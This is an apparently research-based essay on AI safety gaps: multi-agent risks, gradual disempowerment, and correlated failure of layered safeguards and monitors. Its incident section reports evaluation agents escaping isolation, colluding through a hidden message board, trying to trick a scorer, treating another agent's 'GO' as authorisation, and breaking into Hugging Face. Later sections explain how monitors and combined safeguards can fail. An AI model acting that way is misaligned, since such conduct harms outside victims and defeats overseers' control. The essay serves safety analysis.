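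The patchwork idea is plausible, but it depends on how much agents gain from working together. Anthropic found that a coordinated swarm discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents with the same amount of computation. If that were typical, tests of single agents with generous budgets would reveal most of what a group could do. Anderson argues that coordination should matter more in real attacks, where agents can combine flaws found in different places and act in parallel before defenders respond.

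### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents formed a group during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed for separate agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

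OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

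The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer and turned to Hugging Face for clues. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't have, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

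Contact with other agents seems to have changed how some agents behaved. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

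Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. A solo evaluation measures how an agent pursues its own task, but it can't reveal that the agent would sacrifice that task to help other agents, because no other agents are present.

Group behaviour can also depend on a very rare event. One agent started the main message board, though others had set up a less important one a few hours earlier. If, for illustration, one run in 20,000 would start such a board, a developer who examined 1,000 separate runs would have only about a 5% chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.99995^1,000 ≈ 0.05). But once a board exists, other agents only have to find it. The average behaviour of agents tested alone is then a poor guide to what thousands of them will do.

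Wijk and colleagues were limited in what they could establish because they spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

### Was it just a failure of alignment and security?

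There is a good case that the incident was not very new. Cheating and rule-breaking are familiar signs of misalignment, and escaping from a sandbox is a familiar kind of security failure. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that protect its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. When it later tested the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on this evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

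People had also missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, but the people who led the response to a July outage didn't understand what the agents were doing. Anderson concedes that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. This suggests that better work on individual agents and ordinary security could have prevented the attack.

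This objection is mostly right about how the incident began, but it doesn't explain how far the agents got. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They add that it's hard to be sure without more experiments, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI lists unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals among the four patterns of misalignment behind the incident. It thinks the communication began when models generalised from training in which they were supposed to work with other agents. It is now building training environments to teach models to distrust instructions from agents without authority over them, which addresses a group problem.

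Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs. He considers this less serious than what OpenAI's models did. Still, it is harder to attribute such behavior entirely to one company's training when another company's model shows it too, although Anthropic probably trains its agents to work together in similar ways.

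### Groups that no single company controls

The incident was also an easy case in one respect, since OpenAI ran every agent and could stop them all. Reid and colleagues call this "singular governance". Under "federated governance", several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Each step leaves a company with less power to prevent or stop a failure, because it can't retrain or switch off someone else's agent.

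Much less evidence exists about those harder cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared before the Hugging Face incident, calls the evidence from deployed multi-agent systems limited. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) says research on the subject is only beginning, and it identifies risks to electricity grids and social welfare largely by constructing scenarios. Much of the experimental evidence comes from older models in situations that researchers designed to cause trouble. The July incident was a real attack with real victims, but it started in an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often agents from different companies will harm anyone in ordinary use.

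That is a reason to be cautious about predictions, but a weak reason to leave groups untested, since the evidence is thin partly because tests are lacking. Hammond and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected multi-agent risks because advanced multi-agent systems have been rare and tightly controlled, and because even single agents remain an unsolved problem. The first explanation applies less as companies deploy more agents.

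For groups of agents within one company, the developer is the obvious owner. It has the models and the computing power, and it can compare the same agents with and without a way to communicate. It could also check whether they resist bad instructions from their peers. For groups that span several companies, a useful test needs access to rivals' agents and someone to decide who must fix a failure that no agent caused alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, asks for evaluations and sandboxes that test how agents interact, and the foundation joined three other organisations in a $10 million funding call that June. Reid and colleagues try to identify who could act on each risk they examine, and conclude that some fall to no existing actor.

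## How could people lose influence while each AI system obeys?

The two fishing agents did what their companies wanted and still left both companies poorer. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem across a whole society. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, the state and their own culture even if AI systems never band together to seize power.

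People steer the economy, culture and government on purpose, by shopping, campaigning and voting. These systems also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes, enforce the law and make what others read and watch. A state that ruins its taxpayers, for example, soon runs short of money. Kulveit and colleagues think society has stayed in line with human interests only because it depended on human participation, and that this dependence will fade as AI offers a cheaper or better substitute in almost every role.

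### The economy, the state and culture

A company that replaces staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to do the same. Their customers may well gain. But as wages become a smaller share of all income, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to sell to each other and to the owners of the AI systems. Companies also stop involving people in decisions about hiring and investment, because waiting for them slows things down.

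Citizens pay taxes and staff the state's security forces and legal system. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can refuse to process an unjust order. A government that ran its forces and offices on AI would have less to fear from such refusals. According to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments until liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution. That timing fits the theory that people gained influence because states needed them economically, but a lot else changed in the same period, so the timing alone can't prove it.

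The argument about culture impressed even Tom Davidson, a critic. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he writes that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. An ideology that left its followers unable to work would weaken the society that spread it. That limit disappears if AI does the work. AI would also produce much of the writing, art and companionship that shape what people want.

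Kulveit and colleagues expect that if people lose influence over one social system, such as the economy, they will lose influence over others too. Companies that grow rich on AI can pay for lobbying and advertising. A state that depends on those companies' taxes has a reason to relax the rules on them, and a public used to taking advice from AI may not object to handing over more decisions. These links could also work in people's favour, since voters who still have power can tax the companies and fund independent journalism. The argument therefore needs a reason why losses of influence would spread faster than people could reverse them. Competition is the obvious candidate, because a company or country that keeps slower humans in charge falls behind one that doesn't.

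Raymond Douglas, another co-author, thinks the argument involves more than competition. Institutions already tend to gather influence for themselves, and a technology can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do. A world government that ended competition might therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Why obedience doesn't prevent it

A manager tells one AI system to cut costs, a minister tells another to draft a law, and a studio asks a third for a popular series. All three can obey perfectly while people in general lose influence, because nobody asked the systems to preserve it. Better alignment may speed up this loss, since employers will replace people sooner if the replacement is reliable.

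People can also stay formally in charge without having much say. Suppose an official has to approve 2,000 AI-drafted benefit decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 14.4 seconds for each one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people still vote but have no real power. Officials already make hurried decisions, but that doesn't show the process would go that far.

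### An illustration: a state that stops living off wages

Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, of which 60 come from wage taxes. After years of automation it still collects 100, but only 15 come from wage taxes. The numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that tax revenue rises and falls in proportion to wages and profits.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from wages | 60 | 15 |
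| Revenue from AI companies | 20 | 65 |
| Other revenue | 20 | 20 |
| Effect on the budget of a training scheme that costs 4 and raises wages by 10% | +2 | −2.5 |
| Effect on the budget of a law that raises AI profits by 10% and cuts wages by 10% | −4 | +5 |
| Wage taxes lost if workers who earn half of all wages go on strike | 30 | 7.5 |

Before automation, the training scheme pays for itself and the law loses money. After automation, a treasury concerned only with its budget would drop the scheme and pass the law. It would also have less to fear from a strike.

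One objection Douglas collected is that prosperity may grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. In the example, growth can make people worth investing in again without restoring their bargaining power. If total revenue grew to more than about 267, the 15% that came from wages would be large enough for the training scheme to pay for itself again (10% of 15% of 267 is about 4). But the law would still be profitable, and the strike would still cost only 7.5% of the budget.

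These numbers imply disempowerment only under further assumptions. The most doubtful is that revenue drives policy. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, but governments still court them because they vote. So votes would also have to stop influencing policy, perhaps because officials no longer understood or controlled what the administration did. AI would have to replace soldiers and civil servants, or people would keep the leverage those jobs give them. AI companies would have to depend little on ordinary households as customers, since otherwise a law that impoverished households would also cut the companies' profits. And most citizens would have to own little of these companies.

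Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and little from their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, where citizens receive generous public benefits but can't vote out their government. The real Saudi case fits the theory better than the paper's version, because the theory predicts that people lose influence, which can happen while they live comfortably. Norway fits the theory less well, since it grew rich on oil and remained democratic. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so institutions built beforehand may matter a great deal.

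### What 1.5 million conversations show

Nobody has measured a society-wide loss of influence to AI. The largest related study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They count someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, they mainly measured the potential for these things. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's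 ratings were within one level, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually happened:

- In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and often to have acted on it.
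- In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote, and then told Claude that they regretted it.
- They found no cases of distorted value judgements, though these would be hard to detect.

The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

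Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but because ratings were optional, part of the rise may come from a change in who left them. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with this potential, but less often when they showed signs of having acted against their values.

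This is only indirect evidence for what Kulveit and colleagues claim, because it concerns individuals in single conversations with one company's product. Someone can follow terrible advice about a relationship and still have a job, a vote and some say in how the country is run. A country's citizens could also all get accurate and respectful answers from Claude while their government stopped needing them. Software work looks very safe by this measure, even though programming is one of the first places to look for AI replacing people.

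Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection. They expect people who work with AI to outcompete people who work alone, before AI competes by itself. If these teams' work no longer reflects human values, important work could stop reflecting those values while people still do some of it. But the study has no data on whether this is happening. Its finding about ratings is more useful, since it casts some doubt on the hope that people will dislike the early stages of losing control and stop them.

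### Could states or AI advisers protect people?

The simplest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that states can tax AI and share the money. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a state could afford this if it taxed enough. In the simulation, states with adequate taxes stayed solvent, while a state with a 15% income tax and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) fell into a debt spiral. When AI companies could respond to a tax on AI by supplying less, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level. The simulation also assumes full employment, which is a strong assumption for an automated economy.

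Even a state that can afford redistribution has to be willing to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would make people depend on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. The token-tax paper therefore urges governments to tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. (A token is a small piece of text that a language model processes.) That makes sense as a way to set up benefits, but the tax would also increase the share of revenue that comes from AI, which would weaken that same incentive.

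Giving people shares in the companies may work better than giving them benefits. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews proposals to give every citizen capital or to invest through a state-owned fund, known as a sovereign wealth fund. People who held shares directly would also have votes in the companies, and a government that confiscated those shares would alarm other investors. But property rights depend on courts and police too, and people who lost their savings would be in much more danger if they couldn't earn wages.

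Others hope that aligned AI will protect people by warning them and acting for them. An AI adviser could explain to voters that a new law would weaken them. It could also invest their savings as skilfully as any other AI system, so their share of wealth would hold steady. This objection is strong because it is hard to see why people with good advice would fail to avoid a disaster that their advisers could foresee.

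But a warning doesn't change anyone's incentives. A company might believe its adviser's prediction that automation will weaken workers everywhere, and still lose money if it were the only one to hold back. Advisers could also help by negotiating binding agreements. Douglas thinks near-perfect bargaining between aligned AI delegates would greatly reduce many, but not all, of the dangers from AI.

Relying on an adviser can itself reduce a person's control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person and one adviser. It defines disempowerment as the value of what the person could have achieved with no adviser, minus the expected value of what they go on to do, both judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 10 alone but can expect only 7 with the adviser, their disempowerment is 3. A good enough adviser makes it negative, meaning the person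 gains. Under certain assumptions, the more influence the adviser has, the less the person can secure by ignoring the advice, even if their goals never change. The model doesn't cover advice that changes people's goals, and it can't show what happens when millions of people consult similar advisers.

### Would a few people keep control?

In the tax example, people still own the AI companies and run the government. If their AI systems obey them, it isn't obvious why they would lose power along with everyone else. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He hadn't heard of a version that avoided both and was about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup that used AI. He therefore sees the idea as a useful way to think about those risks rather than an important separate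 one. He describes his notes, which came from a couple of days' work, as rough.

The people at the top could become figureheads. Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything ended up with very little freedom to act. English history is a mixed precedent because Charles I and James II lost power to armed opponents rather than to helpful servants. Parliament's side executed Charles after a civil war, and James fled an invasion. But competition could push modern leaders to hand over decisions they'd prefer to keep, and an AI system that pursues a ministry's targets may not serve the minister's interests.

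Davidson is probably right that reliably obedient AI systems are more likely to lead to rule by a few people than to the loss of all human control. Rule by a few calls for different remedies, such as stronger checks on officials and owners. But the paths to the two outcomes could look much the same to most people, because they would lose their influence in either case. Rule by a few could also arise without a deliberate seizure of power.

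### Could something else happen first?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. People first have to align very capable AI, and they lose if they fail. They then have to find a stable arrangement that keeps them in control even though AI outcompetes them at nearly everything. He considers gradual disempowerment the default path if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

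That order is a good reason to put more effort into alignment, but the phases could overlap. A misaligned system could more easily take over a country that had already handed its army and power grid to AI.

Resistance could also interrupt the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that counteracts it. These scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, though people have often organised against changes they feared. He expects people to react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as customers who think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Expectations of very advanced AI could therefore cause major conflict before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

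Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. In the tax example, the same strike costs the state 30 units before automation and 7.5 afterwards. Opposition is therefore more likely to work early, when people have less evidence that anything is wrong.

### Douglas's research projects

In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (May 2025), Raymond Douglas listed projects he wanted others to take on. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans people sent him.

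Some projects are conceptual, such as working out how this risk interacts with misalignment and coups, finding the best versions of the counterarguments, and describing a future that is good and achievable. He suggests that historians and social scientists study what keeps property rights stable, how Britain's aristocracy lost power with little bloodshed, and why Norway didn't become a rentier state. Technical researchers could simulate societies of hundreds of AI agents or build benchmarks that reward AI for working well with people instead of replacing them. He also wants a mathematical theory of how a group and its members shape each other's goals, though he expects a full version to be extremely hard to develop.

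The project he most wished he could do himself, and was making no effort to do, was to find indicators of gradual disempowerment. Governments can't respond to a slow loss of influence if nobody can detect it. But an indicator can mislead once people start to manage it, and a state that gains from the process may not want to publish one. (In the tax example, the wage share of revenue would be a cheap place to start.)

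Later work covers parts of the list, though the list may not have prompted it. Douglas had asked for research on how AI affects its users, and he later co-wrote a study of this with Sharma and others. Davidson and Jedlička developed counterarguments, and the model of the adviser adds some mathematics for a single person. Work on the indicators seems to have progressed less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone, and suggests that detection methods could follow as the concept becomes clearer.

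*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, May 2026) names four organisations that work on the risk or "at least" note it. The AI Objectives Institute has a stream of work on it, and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group includes one of the paper's lead authors. For the other two, Collins only quotes warnings that people could become enfeebled by depending on AI. Research groups like these could develop the indicators, but tax authorities and statistics offices hold much of the data and have no mandate to watch for the risk. Kulveit also attributes the gap to specialists in each field passing the problem on to another field.

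## Can several safety methods fail together?

Specialists within AI safety can also leave a problem to each other. Defence in depth relies on several safeguards, which different teams often build and test. How much protection they provide together depends on whether they tend to fail at the same time, and a team can do its own job well without finding that out.

OpenAI combines three kinds of safeguard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security limits what a model can reach. People usually picture this approach as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice is a safeguard with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up.

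### What independence is worth

Suppose three safeguards each fail to stop 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, meaning that one safeguard's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, then 0.1% of dangerous actions (10% × 10% × 10%) get past all three. If they always fail on the same actions, 10% get past, the same as with only one safeguard.

Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for one shared reason, such as vibration, heat or poor maintenance. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the subject, starting with a 1975 study of reactor safety.

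The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the chance that one safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables every safeguard at once. With *n* safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that all the safeguards fail separately. If *p* is 0.1, β is 0.2 and *n* is 3, the result is 0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%. That is about twenty times the 0.1% chance there would be if the safeguards failed independently.

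| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind after the third barely reduces the risk, because the total can't fall below βp. Even a small common cause matters when people are relying on the risk being very low. With three safeguards, a β of 1% roughly doubles the risk, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

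The formula is crude and doesn't account for a cause that disables, say, two safeguards out of three. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so their records quickly go out of date. The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker or a capable misaligned model might search for a weakness that several safeguards share.

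### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The classic test of independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Engineers were already using two-version systems to control the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that people who work separately make different mistakes.

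*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. The researchers asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew the experiment's purpose and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a more thoroughly tested program.

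Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, given each program's individual failure rate. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Many of these shared failures came from similar gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in pure mathematics but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed each affected programs from both universities, so a shared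 teacher can't explain them.

Most of the students had little professional experience, and their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Still, the experiment only had to show that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, and it did that convincingly.

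Their counts also show that the extra versions were useful. An average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. Failure was therefore more than 50 times rarer when both programs had to fail, though it would have been nearly 2,000 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

### Which alignment methods share weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025) ask the same question about AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They consider seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, and reason through which methods each condition threatens.

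Dung and Mai find that three of the methods share almost all of their weaknesses. All three are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces many of those preferences with another model's judgements, based on written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

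| Condition | Why it threatens all three cheap methods | A method that might survive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | The supervisor can't judge the new system's work | Representation engineering |
| Models become deceptive early in training | A model can behave well just to get through training | Debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | The methods don't reliably prevent this | Representation engineering |
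| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | The feedback is unreliable | Representation engineering |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | The methods rely on it carrying over | Scientist AI |

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then changes them. Scientist AI is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. In iterated amplification, people repeatedly break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn from. The last two avoid many of the weaknesses in the table, but they would be expensive or produce less capable systems, so competing companies have a reason not to use them.

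Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering would cover nearly all the conditions if a developer could use them together. This idea depends heavily on debate, which they credit with exposing deception on the assumption that it works. They knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

They call their analysis exploratory, and it can't give a value for β. Two methods could share five weaknesses and still rarely fail together if the conditions that trigger those weaknesses are unlikely. One very likely condition would cause more joint failures than several unlikely ones. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and security, which is a large omission because a good sandbox can contain a deceptive model even when its training has failed.

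Other safeguards may also come to share the models' weaknesses. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the agents, their monitors and the testers that look for holes in the sandbox all come from one family of models, a blind spot in that family could weaken all three.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

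Using models from different companies is an obvious way to avoid a shared blind spot. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another, and looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that one Google model and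 one from the company Writer were directly related, but the two agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so a developer using both would have gained hardly any diversity.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The agreement rate also differs from β because it doesn't measure how often two models get the same question wrong. But it matters directly when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company.

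*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also discusses a parallel study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which used a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. That study too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and it found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

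Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, and neither measured failures of deployed safeguards. But if the trend has continued, a second model adds less diversity as models improve, just when developers want AI to do more of the checking. The same trend could also lead large numbers of deployed agents to make the same mistake at once.

This has become a practical question again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, and that people have started to experiment with many versions now that language models can write them cheaply. But 27 versions from one model are likely to have more in common than 27 versions written by different students.

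### When one safeguard weakens another

One safeguard can also make another less effective, even if the two have no weakness in common. This interference differs from a shared failure, in which one cause defeats both safeguards.

The best-known risk of this kind is that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to the monitors that check it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model in training. The rule is sensible, but the people who run the training have to follow it mainly for the benefit of the people who run the monitors.

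Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 10% of risky situations and a monitor misses 10% of those attempts, so harm gets through in 1% of risky situations. A new training method then halves the attempts to 5% but makes the model harder to read, so the monitor now misses 30% of them. Harm now gets through in 1.5% of risky situations (0.05 × 0.3). The training team can truthfully report that it halved harmful attempts, and so can the monitoring team report a 10% miss rate if it last tested the monitor on the old model. Someone who read both reports would not learn that the system as a whole had become less safe.

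The 27 students were in a similar position. Every program passed its own 200 tests, and the shared failures appeared only when Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same inputs. Testing one method at a time is the cleanest way for AI researchers to find out whether it works. But testing the methods together requires access to every safeguard, and someone has to repeat the test whenever a safeguard changes. This work can easily end up belonging to no department, and a researcher who does it has no new method to publish.

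Testing the combination would take relatively few attempts at the failure rates used here. If a developer made 300 realistic attempts to get past all three safeguards at once, a 2% failure rate would produce about six failures, while a 0.1% rate would usually produce none. Proving extreme reliability is far harder, because a developer would need about three million attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

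Tests can also miss the situations that matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

### Aren't imperfect layers still worth having?

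Safeguards can be useful without being independent. In the beta-factor example, three safeguards cut the failure rate from 10% to about 2%. Lecture slides from the University of Washington suggest that N-version programming may give an additive rather than a multiplicative benefit. That looks too pessimistic given Knight and Leveson's data, in which an average pair of programs did far better than a single program.

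This reply is a good argument for adding safeguards but a much weaker one for deploying a dangerous model, because the decision to deploy depends on how much risk remains. A developer who would accept a 0.1% chance of failure but not a 2% chance could make the wrong choice by multiplying three safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent.

A less reliable safeguard can also add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons than the existing safeguards. Suppose a developer has two safeguards with *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, which fail together 2.64% of the time. Adding a third of the same kind reduces this to 2.05%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but shares no cause of failure with the others, reduces it to about 0.8% (0.0264 × 0.3). Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research funding, and say that an unusual method can deserve priority over a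 more reliable one that resembles what developers already have.

A team that competes on its method's individual score would probably choose the wrong safeguard here, because the right one makes sense only to someone looking at the whole set.

### Safety cases

One proposed remedy is to require someone to write a safety case for the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Other industries where failure can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and divides the possible arguments into four categories. The simplest is that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe.

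That argument gets harder to make as models improve, so developers have to rely more on their safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards success.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

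The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring in one document. They recommend attacking the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model it is meant to hold, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and using a monitor that can pause a run automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether this would be enough, but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

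A safety case could help identify common causes of failure because its writer has to set out what each safeguard depends on. If the same model family is used for both alignment and monitoring, a reviewer can ask what happens when that family is wrong. But a safety case can also wrongly assume that safeguards fail independently. A writer could multiply three honest failure estimates of 10% and report a combined risk of 0.1%, and the document would look more rigorous than one with no calculation. To prevent this, a reviewer could insist on testing the safeguards together and require the developer to prove any claim of independence.

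The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that continue through internal use and public release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. This comes fairly close to making someone responsible for the combined protections within one company, though the people responsible are still accountable to OpenAI.

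## What falls between alignment, misuse and security work at AI developers?

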